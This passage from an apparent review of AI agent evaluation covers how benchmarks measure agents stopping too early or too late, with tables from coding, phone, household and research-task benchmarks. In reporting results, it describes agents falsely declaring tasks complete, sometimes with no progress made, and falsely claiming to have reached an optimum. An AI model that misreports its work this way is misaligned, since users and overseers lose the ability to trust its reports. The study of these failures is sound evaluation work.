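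That figure is much higher than the share of runs that lost a correct fix. It includes 266 runs in which the agent edited the right file at least three times but none of the edits survived, and those edits may all have been wrong. In the other 97 runs, the agent made an edit that resembled the reference patch, then spoiled it with a later one. On closer comparison, 5 of these 97 edits matched the reference exactly and 25 nearly did. The five exact matches passed the hidden tests, as expected.

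The confirmed losses are therefore 5 runs out of 914. The true number is probably higher, since a correct patch doesn't have to resemble the reference. Cim and colleagues' method is better for counting losses because it tests every patch, whether or not it resembles the reference.

In one of the five runs, Qwen3-32B had to stop Django, a web framework, from adding a length check to text fields with no maximum length. It wrote the reference fix at turn 34. At turn 48 it tried to make the same fix again and accidentally deleted a neighbouring line that the field needed. The final patch contained only a script for reproducing the bug.

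Across the 97 runs, the median gap between the good edit and the damaging one was 6 steps. These runs made up about 10 to 11% of failures among both short and long runs (914 failures in total), so an overly long history doesn't seem to be the main cause.

Kim and colleagues suggest freezing any edit that passes the tests. This would have rescued the five runs, but their check used the benchmark's hidden tests, which an agent doesn't have while working. An agent that relied on its own tests could also freeze a wrong patch. Kim and colleagues estimate that testing after every edit could multiply the number of test runs by 10 to 40.

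### Is the checking redundant?

No step after the first correct patch can improve the benchmark score, but the agent has to decide when to stop without hindsight. The high share of correct first edits is a misleading guide for that decision because it counts only runs that reached a correct patch at some point. On Verified, about 44% of Qwen3-Coder's runs did, and the first edit was correct in 82% of those, or about 36% of all runs. Always stopping after the first edit would therefore have lowered its success rate from 43.8% to about 36%. For Laguna-XS.2 on Multilingual, the rate would have fallen from 48% to about 25%.

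An agent can wait for better evidence, such as a passing test. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, studied how good this evidence is in about 6,000 runs of eight open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified tasks. They ran the hidden tests on intermediate patches and recorded when the agent first saw the repository's own tests pass on its patch.

After the agent's tests first passed, the main model, Qwen3.6-27B, issued 18 more commands. These accounted for 42% of the cost of such runs in mini-SWE-agent and 66% in SWE-agent. In mini-SWE-agent, 80 to 87% of the runs ended with the same patch the agent had at the first pass. The hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs in which the agent's tests had passed, so the extra commands were not necessarily wasted. Stopping at the first pass in mini-SWE-agent would have reduced the total cost by 24 to 31% but lowered the success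 rate by up to 3.9 percentage points.

Tests that the agent writes itself can be even weaker evidence. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the precision of an agent's verification, the share of accepted patches that are correct, was only 26.8% before training and 41.7% after it. One explanation, from *ExecCritic* (2026), is that an agent that misunderstands the issue can carry the same misunderstanding into both its fix and its tests. More tests from the same agent may then add steps but little evidence. *ExecCritic* instead has a separate agent write the tests without seeing the proposed fix, although both agents can still misread the issue in the same way.

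Termination lag is an upper limit on what better stopping could save in successful runs, and a poor target for an agent. Yang and colleagues found that for Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, stopping each successful run at its first correct patch would save 39% of the total cost. A rule that could stop only when the agent's tests had just passed would save at most 25% without losing any solved tasks, and even that would require using the hidden tests to choose when to stop. In SWE-agent, where the model runs its tests more often, the limit for such a rule is 57%.

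Some of the checking seems excessive. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3.6-27B at its first passing test whether to submit, and it chose to submit in 6 to 7% of 439 cases. In 61 to 72% of the cases where it continued, the patch already passed the hidden tests. In the rest, the patch still failed them, so submitting would have been a mistake.

The value of further work also depends on the model. When Qwen3.6-27B changed its patch after the first passing test, it repaired 12 to 14 more patches than it broke for every 100 it changed. For Qwen3.8-27B, the margin was 24. DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke 20 more than it repaired, so stopping at the first passing test would have raised its success rate by 1.7 percentage points. These margins may not hold for the strongest agents, because none of the models was proprietary and they ran with extended reasoning turned off where possible.

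### Checking because the prompt asks for it

Some of the work agents do after reaching the goal comes from their instructions. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) found that a prompt's wording can change how an agent verifies its work even when the task stays the same. The standard prompt in mini-SWE-agent tells the model to test edge cases, so an agent that does this after a correct fix is following its prompt.

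In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) removed this instruction for two models and told them not to write new test files. The agents could still run the repository's existing tests.

| Model | Input tokens | Issues solved out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | −49.0% | 317 → 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | −32.9% | 300 → 291 |

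Neither drop in solved issues is statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the tests were useless. Each model attempted each issue only once per prompt, and the results are also compatible with a loss of 6.4 percentage points for Kimi K2 Thinking.

If Kimi K2 Thinking lost the 13 issues because it tested less, the extra work under the standard prompt used about 12.6 million input tokens for each additional issue solved, 12 times the model's average of 1.05 million per solved issue. That could be worthwhile for a fault in a payment system and wasteful for a cosmetic bug, but counting steps after the first correct patch doesn't distinguish the two cases.

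### Too much checking and too little

*AgentLens* scores how a coding agent worked as well as whether it succeeded. It compares each run with other successful runs on the same task and considers the order in which the agent explored, edited and tested. Of 1,136 successful runs by eight models on 47 tasks, 122 (10.7%) scored low enough to be labelled "Lucky Passes". Five of these, all by GPT-4.1, were classified as excessive exploration.

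In one of the five runs, GPT-4.1 made a one-line fix to Django at step 6. It explored for another 35 steps before it ran the relevant tests at step 43, and they passed. It then spent 57 more steps reading the same directories, and the last five produced identical listings. The whole run used 2.6 million tokens.

The log records no edit after step 6, so the termination lag was probably 94 of the 100 steps. Only the last 57 came after the agent had seen its tests pass, and these are much easier to call waste than the 37 before them. Splitting the lag at the first passing test would separate the steps an agent takes to find out whether its fix works from those it takes once it has some evidence that it does.

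Five runs out of 1,136 is not an estimate of how often agents overrun, because the category covers only runs with low overall scores and excludes runs with blind retries or loops, which the rules first assign to another category. Cim and colleagues, also using the OpenHands framework, found that the median lag in successful runs was at least 6 steps for every model whose median they report.

*AgentLens* also identifies 19 successful runs, 17 of them by Claude Opus 4.6, that lasted at most 8 steps and included no verification. Their termination lag would be close to zero, which would make them look ideal, even though the agent had no test result showing that its fix worked. The study's scores can't show whether skipping the tests was a mistake, because the reference runs usually include testing and a run without it scores lower by design.

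Another 41 of the Lucky Passes appear to be partial fixes that passed because the benchmark's tests didn't cover the rest of the problem. If an agent then completed such a fix, termination lag would count that useful work as overrun. However, *AgentLens* assigns its categories automatically, and it describes two of its successful runs as containing no edit to the source code. Some of its logs or outcomes are probably wrong, so someone would need to check the 41 cases by hand.

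## Scoring the decision to stop separately from the task

Termination lag covers only runs that reached the goal, so it can't show how often agents stop too soon. Several benchmarks record what ended each run and whether the agent had completed the task by then, which lets them count both agents that stopped too soon and agents that continued after completing the task.

### Early and late stops on phones

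Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *MobileAgentBench*, tested five agents on 100 tasks in simple Android apps, such as adding an item to a calendar. Their software watches the screen and the agent's button presses, and records a success as soon as the agent reaches the goal. If the agent then keeps going, the task remains a success but counts as a late stop. They report two rates:

early-stop rate = early stops / failed tasks

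late-stop rate = late stops / successful tasks

Wang and colleagues call the early-stop rate the "false negative rate" and the late-stop rate the "false positive rate". These names make sense only if a "positive" is a task that still needs work. They are easy to misread, because an agent that stops early has wrongly judged the task finished, which sounds like a false positive.

AutoDroid and AppAgent made opposite errors. AutoDroid stopped early in 93% of its failures. AppAgent did so in only 17%, but it stopped late in 40% of its successes, even though it completed more tasks than any other agent. AutoDroid's published late-stop rate of 1% doesn't fit the definition, because it completed 27 tasks and a single late stop would give a rate of about 4%. The published figure must come from several runs or from a different denominator.

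*SPA-BENCH* (Chen, Yuen and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 phone agents. Its premature termination rate is the share of runs in which the task was not complete, among those that the agent ended by declaring it complete. Its overdue termination rate is the share of runs in which the agent had already completed the task, among those that reached the step limit.

In SPA-Bench, an agent terminates prematurely whenever it wrongly declares a task complete. An agent that sets an alarm for the wrong time and then stops counts as premature, even though its mistake was in setting the alarm, not in when it stopped. A better rule for when to stop might not help such an agent unless it also led the agent to check its work.

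### How the denominator changes the rate

The SPA-Bench results for 150 tasks in English-language apps are detailed enough to calculate the number of runs behind each rate. This table gives those numbers for three agents.

| | M3A | AutoDroid | SeeAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent declared completion | 127 | 89 | 30 |
| – task not complete (premature) | 31 | 44 | 3 |
| Run reached the step limit | 23 | 51 | 116 |
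| – task already complete (overdue) | 0 | 4 | 32 |
| Run ended in an error | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Tasks completed | 96 | 49 | 59 |
| **Premature stops as a share of** | | | |
| runs the agent ended | 24% | 49% | 10% |
| all runs | 21% | 29% | 2% |
| failed runs | 57% | 44% | 3% |
| **Overdue runs as a share of** | | | |
| runs at the step limit | 0% | 8% | 28% |
| all runs | 0% | 3% | 21% |
| successful runs | 0% | 8% | 54% |

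MobileAgentBench divides premature stops by failed runs, which gives M3A a higher premature rate than AutoDroid. If we divide by the runs each agent ended, M3A's rate is half of AutoDroid's. M3A made fewer premature stops (31 against 44), but they form a larger share of its failures because it had only 23 other failures, against AutoDroid's 57. Dividing by failures therefore raises an agent's premature rate when it avoids other kinds of failure.

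The right denominator depends on what the reader wants to know. A user who sees an agent declare success needs the error as a share of self-ended runs, which is the chance that the declaration is false. A developer who wants to know how many tasks the error affects needs it as a share of all runs. As a share of failures, it is an upper limit on the fraction of failures that better stopping could prevent.

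SeeAct's overdue rate has the same problem. SeeAct failed to stop after more than half of the tasks it completed, but its published rate is 28% because most of the 116 runs that reached the step limit were ordinary failures.

In SPA-Bench, Chen and colleagues observe that agents with a low premature rate tend to have a high overdue rate, and suggest that each agent has an internal threshold for declaring success. SeeAct fits this pattern, but the evidence from the other agents is weak. MobileAgent had almost the same premature rate as SeeAct (11%) but an overdue rate of only 9.5%. SeeAct's premature rate also comes from only 30 runs, and OdysseyAgent has no premature rate because it never ended a run itself.

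### One outcome for every run

MobileBench-OL, the benchmark of Chinese phone apps, uses all runs as the denominator. Wu and colleagues place each run in one of four categories: success, early termination (the agent declared completion too soon), overdue termination (the agent met the task's conditions but kept going until the step limit), and other failure. The step limit is three times the number of steps a person needs. The table gives results for the 310 tasks in the main set, with a final column calculated from the others.

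| Agent | Success | Early | Overdue | Other failure | Early, as a share of runs the agent ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 61.0% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 19.4% | 22% |
| UI-TARS | 46.8% | 18.4% | 7.4% | 27.4% | 28% |
| Mobile-Agent-V2 | 46.5% | 53.5% | 0% | 0% | 54% |
| M3A | 40.6% | 31.3% | 1.6% | 26.5% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 31.6% | 39.7% | 2.9% | 25.8% | 56% |
| T3A | 21.6% | 73.9% | 0% | 4.5% | 77% |

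UI-TARS and Mobile-Agent-V2 have almost the same success rate but stop very differently. Mobile-Agent-V2 declared completion in every run and was wrong in over half of them. UI-TARS was wrong in 18% and often used up its steps instead. The near-tie also depends on MobileBench-OL's rule that an overdue run is not a success. Under SPA-Bench's rule, which accepts such runs, UI-TARS would lead by 54.2% to 46.5%.

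The difference is greater on the 60 longest tasks, which need at least 20 steps. Mobile-Agent-V2 completed two and declared completion too soon in the other 58. UI-TARS completed one, stopped too soon in 8, and failed without declaring completion in 49. Wu and colleagues attribute Mobile-Agent-V2's early stops to a more aggressive stopping threshold.

An early-termination rate based on all runs can fall for reasons unrelated to the decision to stop. Wu and colleagues repeated the main tasks with random disturbances, such as pop-up windows and slow-loading pages. M3A's early terminations fell from 31.3% to 14.8% of all runs, but its success rate also fell, from 40.6% to 16.5%, because it more often got stuck before it could end the run itself. As a share of the runs M3A did end itself, early terminations rose slightly, from 43% to 47%.

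Errors in judging success also affect these rates. When people reviewed UI-TARS-1.5's runs on the main tasks, they found 12 successes that the software had missed. The software recorded 54 early terminations for this agent, so up to 12 of them may have been correct stops.

### Completing a task and reporting it correctly

The phone benchmarks record only that an agent declared completion. VIGIL, Chen and colleagues' benchmark for agents in simulated houses, also checks what the agent reports. Its 1,000 tasks are split equally into eight groups. In the simplest group, the agent has up to 5 steps to click on a visible object and report, and in the longest it has up to 40 steps to clear an obstacle and then use an object.

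To end a run, the agent must report a status such as "success" or "fail". In 125 tasks, it must correctly report whether an object is on or off, or open or closed. The agent sees only the view from its own position, and the environment doesn't confirm whether an action worked. If it did, the agent could report correctly by repeating the confirmation.

Software then compares the report with the hidden state of the house and gives two scores. World completion, *W*, is 1 if the final state satisfies the goal and 0 otherwise. Benchmark success, *B*, is 1 only if *W* is 1, the last action is a report, and the report matches the state. Averaged over all tasks, the gap

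Δ = *W* − *B*

is the share of runs in which the agent completed the task but did not end with a correct report.

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B had almost equal *W*, but their gaps were 3.3 and 22.5 percentage points. InternVL3.5-38B completed 399 tasks and reported 174 of them correctly. Of the other 225, it sent no report for 201 and a wrong report for 24. Doubao-Seed-1.8 completed 404 tasks and reported all but 33 correctly, sending no report for 17 and a wrong report for 16.

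InternVL3.5-38B struggled even in the simplest group of tasks. It clicked on the right object in 79.2% of them, but it both did this and reported it correctly in only 16.0%. Across all the tasks it completed, most of its actions after reaching the goal were further navigation commands.

When models reported correctly, they did so an average of 0.9 to 1.9 steps after reaching the goal. InternVL3.5-38B's average was 1.4 steps, although half of its completed tasks ended without a report. Like termination lag, this average should be shown with a figure for the runs it excludes.

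A low *B* can also have a trivial cause. On tasks about an object's state, the small robotics model RoboBrain2.5-4B had a *W* of 94.4% but a *B* of zero, because it always reported "success" or "fail" instead of a state such as "open". A high *W* is also easy to get on these tasks, since *W* is 1 as long as the agent can see the object.

### How a small gap can hide reckless reporting

The gap depends only on tasks that the agent completed, so false reports of success on other tasks don't affect it. Suppose an agent has to open a fridge and reports success at its first step without moving. *W*, *B* and the gap are then all zero. An agent that did this on every such task would have a perfect gap without completing any of them.

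Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, comes close to this pattern. The next table compares it with five other models. The fifth column is the gap divided by *W*, and the last column covers only runs in which the agent had not reached the goal.

| Model | *W* | *B* | Gap (points) | Completed tasks not reported correctly | False reports of success | Sent a report with the goal unmet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
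| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 1.3 | 2% | 225 | 57% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 3.3 | 8% | 353 | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 4.1 | 16% | 650 | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 4.5 | 15% | 302 | 86% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.2% | 18.9% | 20.3 | 52% | 153 | 42% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 22.5 | 56% | 49 | 14% |

Claude Sonnet 4's gap is close to Doubao-Seed-1.8's, but the model falsely reported success in 650 of 1,000 runs, three times for every correct report. Its gap is small partly because it completed few tasks, which left few that it could fail to report correctly. Dividing the gap by *W* corrects for this and shows that Claude Sonnet 4 failed to report 16% of its completed tasks correctly, twice Doubao-Seed-1.8's share. False reports of success still need a separate count because this ratio covers only completed tasks.

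InternVL3.5-38B has the largest gap and the fewest false reports of success. A user who needs to trust every claim of success might prefer it to Claude Sonnet 4, despite its lower *B*. Chen and colleagues therefore interpret the gap together with the rates of false reports and of runs that end without a report. Of all InternVL3.5-38B runs, 66.1% ended without a report.

To separate missing reports from wrong ones, they also rescored the recorded runs as if each had ended with a report of "success". InternVL3.5-38B's *B* rose from 17.4% to 29.1%, and Qwen3-VL-32B's from 18.9% to 28.9%. The other eight models in the analysis did worse, partly because "success" is never the right answer to a question about an object's state. This rescoring shows how many successes were lost because reports were missing, but not whether either model could have chosen the right moment to report.

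Neither *W* nor *B* rewards an agent for recognising that it has failed. If an agent can't find an object and correctly reports failure, it scores zero on both, just like an agent that falsely reports success.

### Reports of success without any progress

VIGIL's software also measures how much progress the agent had made towards the goal when it reported. In the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, 65 to 88% of false success reports came at zero progress, meaning the agent had not moved closer to the target, changed a relevant object or met any other part of the goal.

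In every model, false reports were rare or absent when the agent was more than three quarters of the way to the goal, so most of these errors were not cases of stopping one action too soon. An agent may have misjudged the state of the house or used the report as a default way to end the run, and the logs fit both explanations.

An agent with zero progress may still have made a reasonable attempt. In the tasks that ask for a single click, an agent that clicks on the wrong object has presumably made no progress. Stopping later would help that agent only if it noticed its mistake.

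### Does feedback on actions improve the reports?

An agent might fail to report because it uses up its steps walking into furniture. Chen and colleagues tested this by telling the agent after each action whether an obstacle had blocked its path and whether it was too far away to use an object. This feedback didn't reveal whether the agent had reached the goal. The table shows changes in percentage points for five of the ten models.

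| Model | *W* | *B* | False reports | Runs without a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +13.9 | +13.0 | −9.2 | −4.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | +12.1 | +12.6 | −4.6 | −8.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | +8.0 | +12.1 | +4.0 | −17.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 | +0.9 | −23.0 | +8.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | −0.6 | +1.5 | −4.0 | +0.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao-Seed-1.8 completed many more tasks and reported nearly all of the additional ones correctly. Their main obstacle had been reaching the goal. Qwen3.6-27B's *B* rose by more than its *W*, so it also reported successes it would previously have missed, perhaps because it had more steps left.

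InternVL3.5-38B ran into obstacles 7.4 times per run instead of 11.9, yet it still ended about two thirds of its runs without a report. Blocked movement therefore doesn't explain most of its missing reports. The test doesn't rule out other explanations, such as a failure to recognise the goal state in the image.

Claude Sonnet 4 made far fewer false reports and took 10.8 steps on average before stopping, up from 6.8, but its *B* hardly changed. Its false reports fell by 23 points, and runs without a report and correct reports of success account for only about 9 of those. The other 14 must have become correct reports of failure or runs that the software ended after repeated invalid actions. If most were correct reports of failure, the feedback improved Claude Sonnet 4's judgement considerably, but *B* doesn't measure that improvement.

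The larger changes are unlikely to be due to chance. Chen and colleagues ran 20 open-weight configurations twice without feedback, and the two values of *B* differed by less than 2 points for 19 of them. They did not repeat the runs of proprietary models such as Claude Sonnet 4, so its gain of 0.9 points could easily be noise.

### Naming the stage of a task during a run

VIGIL scores one report at the end of a run. Wang and colleagues, who surveyed the stop signals in agent frameworks, tested whether models can report their progress throughout a run. They used the telecom tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer. Every message to the customer had to end with a tag for one of four stages: still gathering information, ready to act, something changed but work remains, or completed.

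To find the correct tag, software replays the conversation up to that message and reads the state of the environment. The state is the same in the first two stages, so the researchers accept either tag until it changes. They ran eleven models on all 114 tasks. Four usually left out the tag, and the other seven included it in at least 93% of messages.

The next table shows the share of correct tags for four successive OpenAI models.

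| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

The older models were accurate at the start and end of a task but nearly always wrong in the middle. The newest model was always right in the middle but reported fewer than half of its completed tasks as complete. Two other recent models showed a milder version of this pattern. Claude Opus 5 was right in 94.7% of mid-task messages and 63.6% of messages after completion, while Gemini 3.8 Flash was right in 74.1% of mid-task messages and 63.8% after completion.

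The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra do not count a formatting error. GPT-6 Astra wrapped every reply in a data format that the strict scoring program rejects, so its strict score is zero at every stage. Software that relied on the tag would have received no usable signal from the model.

Most of the mid-task errors would not have ended a run early. In the five models that did worst at this stage, 82 to 90% of the wrong tags were for a stage before any action, which implies that work remains. The other 10 to 18% marked the task as complete. GPT-4.1 was wrong in 94% of mid-task messages, so roughly 9 to 17% of all its mid-task messages would have caused a premature stop if the tag had controlled the run.

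The older models may also have interpreted the tags differently. In a task with several faults, a model that has fixed one and is about to fix the next could choose "ready to act", although the definition requires that nothing has changed yet. The runs whose only wrong tags were mid-task were concentrated in tasks with several faults, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

The newer models' errors may partly reflect reasonable caution, because the score counts it as an error when an agent waits for the customer's confirmation before calling a repair complete. GPT-6 Astra never reported completion in the 42 messages where the problem was gone but the customer hadn't yet confirmed it, or in the 18 messages after it had transferred a customer to a human colleague. In the other 75 messages after completion, it used the right tag 65 times. These counts are approximate because the researchers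 identified confirmations by keywords such as "fixed" or "thanks".

Wang and colleagues also asked models for a report at fixed points in their scripted two-step tasks, such as moving a meeting and then notifying the participants. Claude Opus 5 reported completion correctly in 98.8% of these cases. Its lower score in τ²-bench therefore seems to depend on the setting rather than on a general reluctance to report completion.

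In the scripted tasks, seven other models reported correctly in 0 to 35% of cases after the first of the two steps, and in 54 to 98% once the task was complete. The main errors were leaving out the report and starting the next step without one. Telling the models the true stage closed at most a sixth of the gap between unfinished and finished tasks in the six models where that gap was clear. A low score on stage reports is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't know how far it has got.

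False reports of completion rose much more, from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models, when the researchers removed the tool needed for the last step and assigned that step to another system. The step was still undone, but a model could reasonably have considered its own part finished. When several agents share a task, a report of completion may need to specify whether it covers one agent's part or the whole task.

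The tags can also differ from the real stop signal. τ²-bench has a mode without a customer, in which the model ends the run by calling a function. GPT-4.1 scored zero on 63 of the 114 tasks in this mode and GPT-5.5 on 30, although their tags after completion were about equally accurate. Some of those zeros may come from faulty work rather than stopping too soon.

### Stopping errors labelled from logs

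The scores above all require software that can check whether the agent met the goal. For tasks without such a check, evaluators can label stopping errors by reading the logs. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sorts agent failures into ten types, three of which concern stopping or repetition: premature termination, step loops, and "termination miss" (overrun).

Their tool, AgentScope, first turns a log into a graph. Each step has a structured summary that includes its purpose, the action, the agent's confidence and any signal that the run should end. The tool then checks the graph for each type of failure. A check is a logical condition that is true if the run contains a certain kind of error. For an action that doesn't match its purpose, for example, the condition is

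there is an action step *t* for which aligned(purpose of step *t* − 1, action at step *t*) is false.

The condition is formal, but a language model decides whether "aligned" is true, so the result is only as reliable as the model's judgement. Every failure type, including the two termination errors, has its own condition. If several conditions are true, the tool selects the failure that best explains the bad outcome.

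To test AgentScope, Bi and colleagues inserted a known failure into each of a set of successful runs, which produced 303 failed runs with reliable labels. With GPT-5.1 as the judge and no access to the correct solution, AgentScope identified the right type of failure in 45.9% of runs and the exact step in 31.4%. When GPT-5.1 was instead given the whole log in a single prompt, it identified the right type in only 18.2%. These figures combine all ten failure types, so AgentScope's accuracy on stopping errors alone could be higher or lower.

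The number of premature stops recorded also depends on which mistake the evaluator labels. Suppose a user asks for two train tickets, and the agent misreads the request, books one and stops. An evaluator who labels the first mistake would record a misread instruction, while one who labels the step that determined the outcome might record a premature stop.

This difference affected the results on an older dataset, Who&When, whose annotators generally marked the first mistake. AgentScope often selected a later step in the same chain of errors, such as the step where the agent submitted its answer or ended the run. Two teams could therefore report different rates of premature termination for the same logs.

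Labels drawn only from failed runs also leave out most overrun. If an agent completes a task, wastes 50 steps and then stops, the run still counts as a success and is excluded from the dataset. Bi and colleagues kept only runs in which the inserted error made the task fail, so their termination misses can't show how often agents continue harmlessly after success.

They did not use MAST, a dataset of labelled agent failures that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, because it lists the types of failure in a run but not the step where each occurred or the underlying reason. Labelling a whole run as premature termination helps researchers count such errors, but it doesn't show how much work remained when the agent stopped.

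## Stopping early on open-ended tasks with a time budget

Some tasks, such as making a program run faster, have a score to improve but no point at which they are complete. To judge whether an agent stopped too early on such a task, an evaluator has to estimate how much the score would have risen if the agent had kept working. The evaluator can't call a stop premature just because work remained, since the agent could always do more.

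In extreme cases, an agent has clearly stopped too early. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, gave agents 100 research tasks that lead from a hypothesis to a written report. Runs averaged 92 steps, but one by Qwen3.7-max ended after four turns and about 65 seconds. The agent wrote a hypothesis, then announced that it was stopping and was ready for the next instruction. It ran no experiments and scored zero. Fei and colleagues define premature termination as giving up at the first sign of difficulty, but this agent hadn't met any difficulty and seems to have stopped because it treated an unattended run as a conversation.

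A stop is harder to judge when the agent has already submitted good work and still has hours left.

### Estimating what a stopped run gave up

In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) made such estimates from recorded runs on two benchmarks. AutoLab has 36 research-engineering tasks with budgets of 2 to 12 hours. The team used 665 runs by seven models, with up to three runs per model and task, and graded nearly every version of the work that the agents saved. FrontierSWE has 34 software tasks with a 20-hour limit. Its published data include 1,517 runs by nine models, of which 724 have complete grade records. Both benchmarks keep a run's best score, so the score never falls. Paired figures in this section give AutoLab first and FrontierSWE second.

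On AutoLab, the agent itself ended 66% of runs, after a median of 32% of the time budget. On FrontierSWE, 77% of runs ended before the time limit, after a median of 53% of the allowed time. FrontierSWE doesn't record why runs end, but nearly all of these runs ended soon after a graded submission, which suggests that the agent handed in its work and stopped.

For each run that ended early, Zheng and colleagues looked for other runs of the same model on the same task that were still working and had scores within 5 points of the stopped run's. Suppose one run stops at 60 points while a second has 57 and a third has 30. Only the second is a match, and if it finishes with 66 points, the estimated value of continuing is its gain of 9 points. Unlike progress degradation, this method compares only runs that had similar scores when one of them stopped.

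By the deadline, the matched runs had gained a further 4.8 points (95% interval 2.2 to 7.7) and 7.2 points (4.6 to 9.3). Runs keep their best score, so a gain measured this way can't be negative, and the size of the estimate matters more than its sign.

The estimate could be too high if agents tended to continue when they had more ideas left to try. It could also be too low, because some of the matched runs probably stopped before the deadline too. On AutoLab, stricter matching that included recent gains and the time since the last improvement gave estimates of 4.7 to 8.4 points, so differences in those two factors don't explain the result. Unrecorded differences still might.

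### What agents did before they stopped

Agents tended to stop just after they submitted work for grading, whether or not it had improved their score. The last submission before a stop set a new best 26% and 30% of the time, compared with 47% and 44% for the same runs' other submissions. Among runs of the same model at the same point in the same task, the current score didn't predict which runs would stop.

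In 87% of the final messages on AutoLab, the agent claimed that the work was complete, and in 26% it claimed to have reached an optimum, a theoretical limit or diminishing returns. Agents mentioned the time in only 3% of these messages and checked the clock in only 10% of all runs.

The completion claims were somewhat informative. Another run of the same model later beat 24% of the runs that claimed to have reached an optimum, compared with 46% of the runs that made other completion claims. Since a better result shows that improvement was possible, at least 24% of the optimality claims were wrong.

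About 11% of the stops resembled the four-turn run by Qwen3.7-max. In these runs, the agent announced a next step and ended its turn, wrote a tool call as plain text, or waited for approval when no user was present. In 66% of these cases, another run of the same model later did better. A reminder like the one in Inspect's standard agent could prevent many of these stops.

### Dry spells and headroom

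A simple rule is to stop when the score hasn't improved for a while. Zheng and colleagues tested whether a period without improvement means that little is left to gain. They compared such periods with headroom, how far a run's best score is below a reference level for the task. They again compared runs of the same model on the same task at the same point in the budget, so that differences in model ability and task difficulty wouldn't distort the result.

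| | AutoLab | FrontierSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the odds of a new best in the next step, each time the dry spell doubles in length | × 0.92 | × 0.74 |
| Average size of a new best | 14.2 points | 9.9 points |
| – extra size for a run 10 points further behind | +6.5 | +8.7 |
| Average gain over the next 10% of the budget | 6.6 points | 3.8 points |
| – extra gain for a run 10 points further behind | +2.4 | +3.0 |

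A step here is 2.5% of the budget, not a round of the agent loop. A run of steps without a new best made another new best less likely, although the effect on AutoLab was small enough to be due to chance. Such a run had no detectable effect on the size of the next improvement, which headroom did predict.

A stopping rule based only on time since the last improvement would have treated two GLM runs on one AutoLab task identically. At 35% of the time budget, neither had improved for about 10% of the budget. The run with 65 points later gained 22.7 more, while the run with 91 gained 1.0.

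Part of this pattern is unavoidable, since a run at 91 out of 100 can't gain 22.7 points. Runs that had hardly scored yet also contributed a lot to it. When Zheng and colleagues excluded scores below 5, the extra gain for a run 10 points behind fell to 1.2 and 1.5 points. But the average gain also fell, to 2.5 and 2.0 points, so headroom still made a large difference relative to the average gain.

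An estimate of headroom is only as reliable as its reference level. Zheng and colleagues' stopping rule uses the 75th percentile of other models' final scores on the task as this level. If those earlier attempts were all poor, the level is too low and a promising run will appear to have nothing left to gain.

A human solution can also be too low a reference. *Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao et al., 2026) describes a 24-hour run in which Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a method for compressing the memory that a video model uses. An existing human method compressed it 6.8 times on average, and the agent's reached 19.9 times. The agent kept improving its method after passing twice the human level. A rule that stopped the agent at the human level would have lost most of the gain.

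### When another step is worth its cost

Zheng and colleagues turn these findings into a mathematical rule. At each step, there is some chance of a new best, and continuing has a cost, expressed in points. Another step is worth taking if

chance of a new best × expected size of the improvement > cost of the step.

They assume that the chance depends on elapsed time and the dry spell and never increases as either grows. They also assume that the expected size depends on headroom and never increases as headroom shrinks.

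In an invented example, each step lowers the score by 0.5 points. The chance that a step produces a new best result is 10% just after an improvement and 6% after many steps without one.

| | Run with headroom 20 | Run with headroom 12 | Run with headroom 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected size of a new best | 10 points | 7 points | 3 points |
| Expected gain just after an improvement | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
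| Expected gain after a dry spell | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Best decision | Continue in both cases | Continue just after an improvement, unclear after a dry spell | Stop in both cases |

The run with headroom 20 should continue even if it hasn't improved recently, because its expected gain of 0.6 exceeds the value of the resources it would use. Even if the run with headroom 4 has just improved, it should stop. Continuing won't become worthwhile later, because its headroom can only shrink and its chance of a new best can't rise above 10%.

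The length of the dry spell matters only for the run in between. After a dry spell, the next step's expected gain is too small to justify the step by itself, but a new best would also restore the 10% chance for later steps. Looking only one step ahead is therefore not enough to decide whether this run should stop.

Zheng and colleagues used gains estimated from other models' runs to calculate how often the dry spell would change the one-step decision. At the cost used for their main results, it would change the decision at about 20% and 28% of steps.

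The assumption that the chance of improvement never rises with time may fail for some runs. ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that last at least 12 hours, describes a run in which GPT-5.5 reconstructed the signal from a gravitational-wave detection. The agent made seven meaningful improvements between roughly the first and fourth hours, then five in the next hour, after it found the part of the analysis that was limiting its score. One run can't disprove an assumption about averages, but a stopping rule based on that assumption could end a run shortly before such a discovery.

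### Persistence and productivity

Researchers often plot the average score of many runs against time. This curve can flatten because agents make slower progress or because more of them have stopped. Zheng and colleagues separate the two effects:

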